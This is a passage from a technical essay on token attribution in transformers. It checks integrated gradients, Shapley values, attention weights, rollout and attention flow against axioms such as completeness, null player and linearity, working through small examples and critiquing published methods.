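Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, fed a model only mask tokens and found that its output fell from 1.36 for one token to 0.07 for a hundred. With padding, the output stayed between 0.69 and 1.40. They prefer the mask because when the baseline output is near zero, the scores add up to roughly the output itself. For a logit this is a fairly weak reason, since logits have no absolute scale. The dependence on length seems more troubling, because one mask and a hundred masks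 are evidently not equivalent empty inputs for the model.

Most text-generating models have no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding as their baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu use padding or zeros. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked positions, which makes the mask embedding a more natural baseline. Its developers run integrated gradients from that embedding, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the whole line from mask to token as states from training. That seems right only for the two ends of the line, because in training a position holds either a mask or a token, never a mixture of the two.

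*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* raises a different objection, that the scores are all zero if the line stays inside a flat region of the function. They are, but zero is the correct total in that case, because a gradient of zero along the whole line means that the output is the same at the input and the baseline. The fault lies in choosing a baseline that produces the same output as the input.

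### The number of steps

Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line. For the two-token head, the true total is 3.5, and taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 3.91 with one step, 3.55 with ten and 3.51 with fifty. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true value, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. On BERT, Enguehard measured a gap of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250.

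Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), so a user can compare the two values and add integration steps if they differ. A large gap proves that the scores are wrong, but errors in individual scores can also cancel and leave only a small gap.

Some common post-processing steps also break the guarantee. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses the absolute value of each token's score, so scores of 4 and −0.5 would add up to 4.5 instead of 3.5. Enguehard divides each text's scores by the norm of the score vector, as do Sinha Roy and Kundu. This keeps the ranking and the signs but loses the scale, so a score of −0.5 no longer means that the token lowered the output by 0.5.

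### Paths that stay near words

An embedding table holds one point for each token in the vocabulary, and a straight line from a baseline to the embedding of "good" passes through points that belong to no token. The model never received such inputs in training, so its gradients there may mean little. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far the points on the line are from the nearest real word and proposed a path that stays closer to real words.

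The algorithm starts at the word and works back towards the baseline. It looks up the current word's nearest neighbours and picks one as an anchor, for instance the neighbour with the most dimensions already lying between the word and the baseline. It then adjusts the remaining dimensions so that none of them reverses direction, records the adjusted point, and repeats from the anchor. For a small version of BERT that classifies film reviews, the path's average distance to a real word was 0.227, compared with 0.344 for the straight line, so the path still does not pass through real words.

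Discretized integrated gradients still follows a path from the baseline to the input, so the exact integral is complete. The approximation error is harder to control than on a straight line, where more steps simply make the sum finer. Here, they also add anchors and lengthen the path, and Sanyal and Ren found that the error grew. To reduce it, they had to insert midpoints between existing points instead, and three rounds cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

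Sinha Roy and Kundu first place evenly spaced points on the straight line, then move each one to a nearby word. They report median completeness errors of 15% to 31% for this version and 30% to 110% for Sanyal and Ren's. The second range is hard to reconcile with Sanyal and Ren's own figures, which are below 5% for one of the same models on the same dataset. With a 25% error, if the output changed by 4, the scores could total 3 or 5. All of these methods are complete in theory, but with an error that large, the proof is of little use in judging the scores a user actually gets.

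Enguehard worried about sentences more than words. If all the words move away from the baseline together, the half-formed sentence in the middle might mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding, while every other word stays as it is. Applying the fundamental theorem to word i gives

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = f(x) − f(x with word i masked)

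The right-hand side is a leave-one-out score. Before normalisation, the method therefore uses dozens of gradient computations per word to estimate a number that two ordinary runs of the model would give exactly. The integral also breaks the score down by dimension, but the method then sums over the dimensions. As with other leave-one-out scores, the total over all words generally does not equal the change in output. Enguehard measured a gap of 4.82 on BERT, which more integration steps cannot remove.

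For recent text-generating models, integrated gradients may go wrong near the start of the path from baseline to input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applies the method with a zero baseline and 20 steps to LLaMA-3.2, on a prompt where "Columbia" should decide the prediction, but most of the credit goes to the first few tokens. At α ≈ 0.01 the input is almost zero, and models of this kind tend to put attention they don't need elsewhere on the earliest positions, whatever those contain. The gradients are also very large at this point, so this part of the path dominates the integral. RMSNorm probably contributes, since it divides a vector by its own size and so magnifies small changes to a short vector.

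*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models and require about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. However, its comparison uses the length of each token's vector of scores instead of the sum of the entries. Large positive and negative entries cancel only in the sum, so the summed scores may be less distorted than the plots suggest. *GrAInS* (2025), by contrast, reports that integrated gradients were the most reliable of the gradient methods it compares.

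### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masks and fills it in over a series of steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot (2026) extended integrated gradients to such models in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*.

At each step, the explained output F is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer tokens it has filled in so far. Aswal and Hudelot run the model twice, once with the prompt and once with every prompt position masked, and keep the partly written answer the same. They then choose a layer and record its vectors from both runs, a with the prompt and a′ without. The score of position i is

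Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − a′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢⱼ (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

The formula is the ordinary one with a layer's vectors in place of the embeddings, so the same proofs apply. The scores of all positions add up to the effect of the prompt on F. By linearity, subtracting the scores for one answer from those for another gives valid scores for the difference.

Two of the guarantees are narrower than they sound. Completeness applies to the sum of scores over all positions, including those of the answer. After the first attention block, the answer positions contain information from the prompt, so they receive part of the total score, and the prompt tokens' scores need not add up to the prompt's effect. Implementation invariance applies only to the part of the network above the chosen layer, so two models that compute the same function from text to output can get different scores if their middle layers differ.

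Aswal and Hudelot checked completeness on a single generated text with 1,000 points per integral, and the error never exceeded 0.8% at any of 72 combinations of layer and step. Their experiments use 12 points, and the error could be much larger there because it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of points. The experiments cover one model of 355 million parameters. In one experiment, the model had to follow a chain of facts to an answer, and the scores favoured the correct chain about as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Aswal and Hudelot treat such results as hypotheses to test by intervening on the model.

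### The Shapley value and its payoff

The Shapley value replaces the line with on-off switches:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other tokens. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i, so the formula averages the change that token i makes over all orders of arrival.

The axioms are easy to check by considering each order in which tokens can be added. Within one order, the changes are v(first) − v(none), then v(first two) − v(first), and so on, so they sum to v(all) − v(none). Every order has this same total, so the averaged scores do too. A token that never changes the payoff contributes zero in every order. If the payoff is a weighted sum of other payoffs, each change is the same weighted sum of their changes. For symmetry, we can pair each order with the one in which interchangeable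 tokens i and j trade places, and i adds as much in the first as j adds in the second.

Shapley's original theory sets v(none) to zero. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) instead uses the model's response to an empty prompt as the baseline, because an empty prompt is still a valid input to a language model. Subtracting this baseline from every value of v would make v(none) zero without changing the scores, which depend only on differences between values.

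The two-token head needs four payoffs:

| Tokens present | Absent tokens masked, attention renormalises | Absent values set to zero, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 4 | 3 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Score of first token** | ½(4 − 0) + ½(3.5 − 2) = **2.75** | ½(3 − 0) + ½(3.5 − 0.5) = **3** |
| **Score of second token** | ½(2 − 0) + ½(3.5 − 4) = **0.75** | ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(3.5 − 3) = **0.5** |

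Both columns satisfy every Shapley axiom, so the choice between them depends on the user's question. Masking is better for asking what would have happened without a token, and fixed attention is better for asking how the head computed its output.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to handle absent tokens: replacing them with a fixed reference, averaging over replacements drawn independently of the remaining tokens, and averaging over replacements that are plausible given the remaining tokens. The third keeps the text natural, but it can give a nonzero score to a token the model ignores, which breaks the null player axiom in the sense that matters to most users. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and in the data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, half the time 0 and half the time 1. At (1, 1), the expected output is 0.5 if neither input is known and 1 if either is known. The Shapley scores are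 therefore 0.25 each, although the model doesn't use x₂. Independent replacements give 0.5 and 0. Similarly, "York" makes "New" likely, so "York" can get credit even if the model uses only "New".

The choice also includes the scale of the output. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to the word and image tokens of vision-language models. It defines the payoff using a rule for removing tokens and a function that converts the model's raw output. Changing that function, say from log-probability to probability, changes how the effects of tokens combine, so it changes more than the units of the scores.

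### Redundant tokens and leave-one-out

Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the model to output 1 instead of 0. Removing only one of them leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. The Shapley value averages each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. Whichever of the two is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a case like this to argue for Shapley values.

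Naudot and colleagues consider a payoff of 1 when two inputs are both present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the payoff. The Shapley value gives each input ½, the same scores as when either input alone is enough. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, but integrated gradients do not. With a zero baseline and both inputs at 1, they give each input ½ for both x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either input is enough) and x₁x₂ (both are needed). Leave-one-out scores are therefore more useful for judging whether a token is replaceable, even though they don't satisfy completeness.

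Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also offer a proof that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values. Token i arrives last in one order out of n, and its contribution there is exactly its leave-one-out score. Therefore

φᵢ = (1/n) × LOOᵢ + (its contributions in all other orders) / n!

They argue that the two scores must differ if the second term isn't zero, and that no payoff could make leave-one-out scores into Shapley values. The head with fixed attention is a counterexample to both claims. Zeroing one value at a time gives leave-one-out scores of 3 and 0.5, which are also the Shapley scores. The second term for the first token is 1.5, which is exactly the missing half of its score.

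A token's leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value whenever its average contribution when added earlier equals its contribution when added last, as it does for any payoff without interactions. With interactions the two scores usually differ, and completeness often gives a quicker proof of this, because Shapley values must add up to the total payoff. In the head with masking, the leave-one-out scores of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, so they cannot be the Shapley values of a payoff worth 3.5.

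Any list of token scores is the Shapley value of the payoff that assigns each set of tokens the sum of its scores. This is a further problem with saying that no payoff would work. Calling a score a Shapley value therefore guarantees very little unless the payoff is specified. This also applies to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's result that attention flow is a Shapley value.

Shapley scores also depend on what counts as a player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest treating a group of tokens as a single player when a user wants a score for a phrase. For the classifier that needs "New", "York" and "Times" together, each word gets ⅓, so "New York" gets ⅔ in total. If "New York" is one player, it gets ½. A word can therefore get a higher score just because the model splits it into more fragments. Integrated gradients don't depend on the grouping, because regrouping the dimensions doesn't change the line,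 and a phrase's score is always the sum of its tokens' scores.

### Cost and sampling error

An exact Shapley calculation needs the payoff of every subset of tokens, which takes about a million runs of the model for 20 tokens and more than 10³⁰ for 100. But the number of steps for integrated gradients doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens.

The usual remedy is to sample m random orders and average each token's contribution over them. Each order takes about n runs of the model, so 100 orders of a 1,000-token prompt take about 100,000 runs. In the head with masking, the first token contributes 4 in one order and 1.5 in the other, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1.25. The standard error after m sampled orders is 1.25/√m, or 0.125 for 100 orders, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many orders. In a real model, nobody knows the standard deviation in advance, and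 Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the theoretical bounds on the error can be quite loose.

Checking completeness does not reveal this error, because the changes within any single order already add up to the full payoff. For the head, sampling one order would return either 4 and −0.5 or 1.5 and 2. Completeness also cannot reveal errors in FastSHAP, which predicts Shapley values with a trained network. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, FastSHAP shifts the network's outputs so that they have the right total.

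Restricting the calculation to neighbouring tokens gives an approximation that needs fewer model runs. Naudot and colleagues slide a window of w tokens along the prompt, compute Shapley values inside it while keeping everything outside present, and average the results for each token. This takes about 2ʷ runs per window. A null player still gets zero, but completeness and symmetry can fail. With a window of two, "New", "York" and "Times" get ½ each, for a total of 1.5.

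Naudot and colleagues are mainly concerned about a payoff that changes from run to run. Chatbots usually pick words at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same subset of the prompt can produce two different answers. If the payoff depends on the answer and the software reruns the model each time a subset comes up, the terms in the sum no longer cancel and completeness fails. Naudot and colleagues say null player and symmetry still hold, but only in the sense that a token gets zero if every observed difference is zero. With random answers, that might almost never happen, even for a token the model ignores.

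Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores completeness and reduces the number of model runs. But a second calculation with fresh answers could give different scores that also satisfy completeness. Explaining a logit instead avoids this variation, because the randomness enters only after the model has computed its logits.

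## Do attention weights, rollout and attention flow satisfy the axioms?

Attention weights, rollout and attention flow fail most of the axioms, mainly because they never use the output being explained. Attention weights are still attractive because the model already computes them and they need no baseline or gradients, whereas a Shapley calculation can take thousands of runs. Rollout and attention flow combine the weights of all layers into one score per input token. Despite these failures, researchers have argued for years over whether attention flow is a Shapley value.

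### How the three scores work

Raw attention is the weight one position gives to each token in a single layer, usually averaged over the heads. This is normally the position the model predicts from, which is the last position in a text generator and a special classification token at the start in a classifier such as BERT.

Because positions in higher layers mix information from several tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout and attention flow to trace the weights back to the input. Both methods first account for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the attention block unchanged. If A is a layer's matrix of attention weights and I is the identity matrix, the adjusted weights are

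Â = ½A + ½I

Rollout multiplies these matrices over all L layers:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Each entry of R is the sum of the weights of all paths from an output position down to an input token, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Take a model with two layers that reads two tokens. In the lower layer, both positions give the tokens weights of (0.5, 0.5). In the upper layer, both positions give the two positions below them weights of (0.75, 0.25). After the adjustment, the first position's weights are (0.875, 0.125) in the upper layer, and the two lower positions have (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The rollout scores for the first output position are

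first token: 0.875 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.6875
second token: 0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.3125

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and every node in between must pass on exactly what it receives. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between the output position and that token. A path now carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows:

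first token: min(0.875, 0.75) + min(0.125, 0.25) = 0.875
second token: min(0.875, 0.25) + min(0.125, 0.75) = 0.375

These scores sum to 1.25 because each comes from a separate calculation that can use the full capacity of the network. Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens for flow and with the square for rollout.

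They tested the methods on a small six-layer model that decides whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each token, they measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed when they replaced it with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation between these changes and the methods' scores was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a model that classifies film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and no correlation was above 0.14.

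### Results for each axiom

| Axiom | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No | The total does not depend on the explained output |
| Layer-wise conservation | No | Rollout keeps a total of 1 at every layer, not f(x) |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Softmax never gives a readable token a weight of exactly zero |
| Null player | No | For the same reason |
| Linearity | No | Every logit gets the same scores |
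| Symmetry | No | Interchangeable tokens can have different weights |
| Implementation invariance | No | Different weights can produce the same function |

Completeness fails because each row of attention weights sums to 1, and multiplying such matrices preserves this. In the two-token head from earlier, the output is 3.5 and the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 sum to 1. If both values were ten times larger, the output would be 35 and the weights would still sum to 1. Multiplying the weights by the output would give scores of 2.625 and 0.875, which have the right total but still don't reflect the tokens' different values, 4 and 2.

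Rollout has this problem even in a network built to suit it. Suppose that a model had no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, and that its heads simply averaged the vectors they read. The final vector at position i would then be 2ᴸ times the sum of Rᵢⱼxⱼ over all tokens j, and the logit for a word with unembedding vector u would be

2ᴸ × Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ (u · xⱼ)

Token j's term is its rollout score multiplied by u · xⱼ, up to a constant. Rollout leaves out u · xⱼ, which measures whether the token's content favours the word or counts against it. As a result, rollout scores are never negative, so they cannot show that "slow" counts against a positive review.

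Attention scores violate linearity. Suppose "wonderful" has an attention score of 0.3 when we explain the logit for "positive". It also has a score of 0.3 for "negative", because both logits come from the same run of the model. Linearity then requires a score of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for the difference between the logits, but the attention score is still 0.3. A method that ignores the output can satisfy linearity only if it always returns zero. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limitation for images, where rollout produces one heatmap whichever class has the highest logit. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) distinguishes more generally between attention, which describes how information moves inside a model, and Shapley values, which divide up a prediction.

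Attention weights can also violate symmetry. Suppose both tokens in the head have the value 4. With masking, the output is 4 when one or both tokens are present, so the tokens are interchangeable in the game-theoretic sense, but their attention weights are still 0.75 and 0.25.

### Attention without contribution

The usual argument against attention weights is that a token can receive attention and contribute nothing. If the second token's value in the head changes from 2 to 0, the output becomes 0.75 × 4 = 3. The second token's term in the sum is then zero, but its attention weight is still 0.25.

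Whether this breaks the null player axiom depends on how we define a token's absence. If we set the second token's value to zero and keep the weights, it is a null player and should score zero. If we mask it instead, the output rises from 3 to 4, so its leave-one-out score is −1. A score of 0.25 is wrong in both cases. In a model that returns 5 for every input, all tokens are null players under any definition, but their attention weights still sum to 1, so they can't all be zero as the axiom requires.

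Trained models contain tokens much like the one with value zero, called attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention but carry little useful content. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in models that process images and text. In the models with full attention, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the magnitude of the head's output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's, and removing their contribution barely changed the direction of the output.

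A token with a short value vector can still matter, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors of sinks consistently point away from those of other tokens, and concluded that sinks actively suppress information. A sink also takes up attention that would otherwise go to other tokens, as the token with value zero does in the head. Attention weights can't show either effect, because they are never negative and do not include the values.

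### Scores that no longer depend on the position

Another problem with rollout is that its token scores can become nearly the same for every output position as a model gets deeper. In the two-layer example, the scores are (0.6875, 0.3125) for the first output position and (0.4375, 0.5625) for the second, a difference of 0.25 in each entry. Each further layer in which both positions have the same attention weights halves that difference, so after eight such layers it is about 0.001.

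Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows have no nonzero entries in the same column. They show that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a model, but warn against treating its scores as faithful contributions because rollout omits the values, the feed-forward blocks and the normalisation.

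*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) shows how much those omissions matter. For DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers, the rollout averaged over 512 images has a coefficient of 0.0022. If rollout described the whole computation, all image patches would end up with nearly the same vector. But the model's patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate depth, so the parts that rollout leaves out must keep the vectors distinct.

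Similar results appear in language models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six models, including BERT, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

### Text generators and translation models

In a text generator, the architecture causes part of this concentration. The first position can attend only to itself, so any rollout weight that reaches it stays there as rollout traces back to the input. Suppose every later position gives the first one an attention weight of 0.2 in each of 32 layers. The residual adjustment halves this to 0.1, so the first token's final score is 1 − 0.9³², or about 0.97, regardless of what the token is.

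Attention flow has the same bias, for a different reason. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends flow to text generators and proposes a test for the bias, in which every token should get a score of c when every capacity equals c. Uncorrected attention flow fails this test. The model predicts token n from position n − 1 in the top layer. In a network with at least two layers, token m can reach that position through n − m separate routes, so its maximum flow is (n − m)c and the earliest token gets the highest score.

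Metzger and colleagues divide by a factor meant to remove this difference, but their printed formula simplifies to one plus the total number of tokens minus n. That factor is the same for every input token, so it cannot change their relative scores. Scores divided by n − m instead would pass their test. In their experiments with GPT-2 and a dialogue model, the first token contributed the most to the flow regardless of the input.

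They also handle models that have a separate encoder for the source text, such as translation systems. The encoder's flow network comes first, and its final nodes connect to every decoder layer. The decoder's attention weights on the source text set the capacities of these connections. The target is the decoder position that predicts the next word. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) had already computed flows from decoder layers back to the source words. Each decoder position has one set of attention weights for the source and another for the translation so far, and each set sums to 1. The flow into the target can therefore reach 2, which again is unrelated to the size of a logit.

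### The 2021 proofs

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that no payoff function makes attention weights or rollout scores Shapley values, but that one does exist for attention flow as long as all the tokens or nodes being scored are in the same layer.

Their proof about attention weights starts from completeness. The scores must add up to the payoff, so they take the payoff to be the sum of the attention weights, and a token's score is the total attention it receives. They then consider two kinds of player:

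- A node that reads other nodes has weights that sum to 1. Adding it to any group raises the payoff by exactly 1, so its Shapley value is 1. All such nodes would then have equal scores, which contradicts the assumption that some receive more attention than others.
- An input embedding reads nothing. When it is absent, the attention it received goes to the remaining tokens and the payoff does not change. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, although at least one input embedding receives attention.

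The proof that attention weights are not Shapley values covers only one choice of payoff, so it doesn't rule out that they are Shapley values for another. Completeness fixes the payoff of the full set of tokens but not the payoffs of smaller sets. The proof sets those by assuming that attention moves to the remaining tokens when one is absent. If we instead keep the weights fixed, the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of its weights. In the two-token head, the payoffs are then 0.75 for the first token, 0.25 for the second and 1 for both, so the Shapley values are exactly the attention weights, 0.75 and 0.25. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend the same argument to rollout, so the same limitation applies there.

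For attention flow, they do keep everything fixed. They compute one maximum flow for the whole network and define the payoff of a set of tokens as the part of that flow that passes through them. Tokens in the same layer have no connections between them, so blocking one leaves the recorded flow through the others unchanged. Each token then adds the same amount to every set:

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + flow through i

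The Shapley value averages this constant over all orders, so it equals the flow through the token. The players must all be in the same layer because the same flow passes through every layer, and counting it in two layers would make the scores sum to more than the total flow.

The opposite conclusions for weights and flows therefore come from different treatments of absence. Rollout is also a maximum flow when the network starts from a single output position. That position's weights sum to 1, so it can send out at most 1. Rollout sends exactly 1, and every node below stays within its capacities. By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument, rollout scores are then Shapley values too.

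Metzger and colleagues raised a different objection, that tokens in one layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. For example, two tokens might each have a connection of capacity 0.5 to the same node, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone can send the full 0.5, so adding the other doesn't increase the flow. If the flow is recomputed for each set of tokens, this example refutes the claim that a token always adds the same amount. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid the problem by computing the flow only once, but then the scores depend on which maximum flow the software happens to find.

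### More than one maximum flow

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) makes that dependence its main criticism. A network's maximum total flow is unique, but there may be many ways to route it.

The two-layer example shows this most simply without the residual adjustment. Each upper node attends to the two middle nodes with weights (0.75, 0.25), and each middle node attends to the tokens with weights (0.5, 0.5). The flow starts from both upper nodes.

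| | Most it can receive | Most it can pass on | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First middle node | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Second middle node | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |

The total flow is 1.5. The first middle node is at its limit, so it has to send 0.5 to each token. The second has only 0.5 to send and room for 0.5 on either side, so it can split its flow between the tokens in any way. Token scores of (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) all belong to maximum flows, even though the two tokens are interchangeable, since swapping them leaves every capacity the same. Adding the residual terms doesn't remove the ambiguity. The total becomes 1.75, and the scores can be anything from (1, 0.75) to (0.75, 1).

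The ambiguity can be worse with a single output position. If every weight in both layers is 0.5, the total flow is 1 and all of it can go through either token, so the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that this happens in practice. They built each network twice, once with the flow running from the output to the input and once in reverse. Both versions have the same maximum total flow, but the solver returned different token scores for every sentence they tried.

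Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that the scores cannot be Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique. This does not follow, because the Shapley value is unique only for a given payoff, and each maximum flow defines its own. For example, if a maximum flow gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0.5, the Shapley values of its payoff are also 1 and 0.5. Their claim that the method is not well defined is stronger. The attention weights do not determine the payoff, so two users with the same model and text can get different scores.

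Abnar and Zuidema's original scores don't have this problem because each token's score is the size of a separate maximum flow, and that size is unique. In this example each token gets 1. These scores are symmetric, but they sum to 2, which is more than the 1.5 the network can carry. Metzger and colleagues also use separate maxima. They define the payoff of a set as the sum of its tokens' scores, and call the resulting Shapley property trivial.

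### The log-barrier repair

To get a single answer, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty to the optimisation. Instead of maximising the total flow alone, they maximise

total flow + μ × Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

where fₑ is the flow on edge e, uₑ is the edge's capacity and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so the solution stays away from both limits. The new objective is strictly concave, which means it has exactly one maximum.

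Uniqueness also restores symmetry between the two tokens in the example. Swapping the tokens in the best solution gives an equally good solution. Since there is only one best solution, the swap must leave it unchanged, so both tokens get the same score. With μ = 0.01, each token scores about 0.73 and the total is about 1.46. As μ shrinks, each score approaches 0.75 and the total approaches 1.5.

But the penalty breaks ties by the unused capacity on each edge, which doesn't reflect how the tokens affect the prediction. It also doesn't guarantee symmetry in the game where we recompute the flow for each set of tokens. With the residual terms included, either token alone can carry 1 and both together can carry 1.75, so the tokens are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 0.875. But their log-barrier scores approach about 0.91 and 0.84.

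Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument to prove that their own scores, which come from a unique flow, are Shapley values. The proof is correct when the flow is fixed once and the payoff for a set of tokens is the total flow through them.

### What a Shapley value of total flow is worth

A payoff of this kind is additive, meaning that each token adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. Any list of scores is the Shapley value of some additive payoff, so the axioms barely constrain the scores here. Completeness means the flows add up to the total flow, null player means a token with no flow gets zero, and symmetry means tokens with equal flows get equal scores.

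In a classifier that predicts from one position, the total flow from that position is always 1, whether the model gives its answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Total flow therefore cannot reflect such a model's confidence, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say it does, though they acknowledge that it does not measure whether a prediction is correct.

They also suggest using the null player axiom to infer that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted everything the token contains about the label. The axiom doesn't support this inference, because the payoff is defined without reference to the label. A flow of zero may also only reflect how the solver broke a tie, as the (1, 0) and (0, 1) example shows.

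Metzger and colleagues found that attention flow can give a low score to a token that strongly affects the prediction. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", and it assigned a probability of 0.008 to "positive". Adding a smiling emoji raised the probability to 0.585, so the emoji's leave-one-out score is about 0.58, nearly all of the total. Among the ordinary tokens, attention flow still gave the highest score to "killer", and it gave the emoji a low one. Some individual heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but averaging over the heads hid this.

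### Bringing the output back in

One remedy is to weight attention by its effect on the explained output. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht do this in a version of attention flow. They set each capacity to the attention weight times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and they replace negative products with zero. In the two-token head, the gradient with respect to each weight is that token's value, so the capacities are 0.75 × 4 = 3 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If nothing else limits the flow, each token's score is its own term in the sum.

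This agreement is limited. If the second value were −2, the output would be 2.5, but the scores would be 3 and 0 because the second value's capacity would be zero. Completeness fails because the method discards negative contributions. Linearity fails with more than one layer because a path carries only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows. Suppose a path has two edges, with capacities of 1 and 3 for one logit and 3 and 1 for another. It carries 1 for each logit. For the sum of the two logits, both capacities are 4, so the path carries 4, but linearity requires 2.

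Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, skip the flow network and define payoffs directly from attention. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, again setting negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. The result is a matrix M, where Mᵢⱼ measures how much position i's attention to token j supports the chosen class. They then try three payoffs for a set of tokens S:

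| Payoff | Value of a set with at least two tokens |
|---|---|
| Classification token | Sum of the classification token's entries for the tokens in S |
| Mutual | Sum of Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ over all pairs in S |
| Maximum mutual | Sum of the larger of Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ over all pairs in S |

With the classification-token payoff, each token adds its own entry of M to the payoff of every set it joins, so the Shapley values are the entries of M, as Eggen and colleagues point out. They also test a version without gradients, whose Shapley values are the averaged attention weights of the classification token. This version is a counterexample to the claim, which they repeat from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, that attention weights cannot be Shapley values.

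The mutual payoff does contain interactions, and the Shapley value divides each one equally. If M₁₂ is 0.3 and M₂₁ is 0.1, the pair is worth 0.4 and each token gets 0.2 from it, regardless of which one attended to the other. Eggen and colleagues give a single token its own diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ as its payoff, and their formula for n tokens simplifies to

φᵢ = ½ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ) + (Mᵢᵢ − average of the other diagonal entries) / n

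where j runs over the other tokens. No sum over subsets is needed.

The formula above also works for the maximum mutual payoff if we replace Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ with the larger of the two. We take the maximum within each pair before adding up the pairs, so every pair still has a fixed value. Eggen and colleagues say that no such shortcut exists for this payoff because taking a maximum is nonlinear. They computed it exactly only for texts of up to 15 tokens and sampled 100 sets of tokens for longer ones. The formula makes that sampling unnecessary.

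All three payoffs depend on the chosen class, which is an improvement on total flow, but none of them equals the model's output for a subset of the tokens. Eggen and colleagues call them proxy games and accept that the Shapley values describe the model only as well as the proxy does. For instance, completeness guarantees that the scores add up to a sum of entries in M, which can be far from the logit.

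## Do methods that split token vectors into parts conserve contributions?

A transformer builds the vector at each position by adding other vectors. Norm-based analysis, GlobEnc, ALTI, ALTI-Logit and DecompX try to follow each token's share of that sum through the network. In an attention block, the parts add up exactly to the output vector. Whether the final scores add up to the logit depends on how a method turns the parts into numbers and how it handles the feed-forward blocks. Of these five methods, only DecompX distributes the whole logit.

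### Splitting a layer's output

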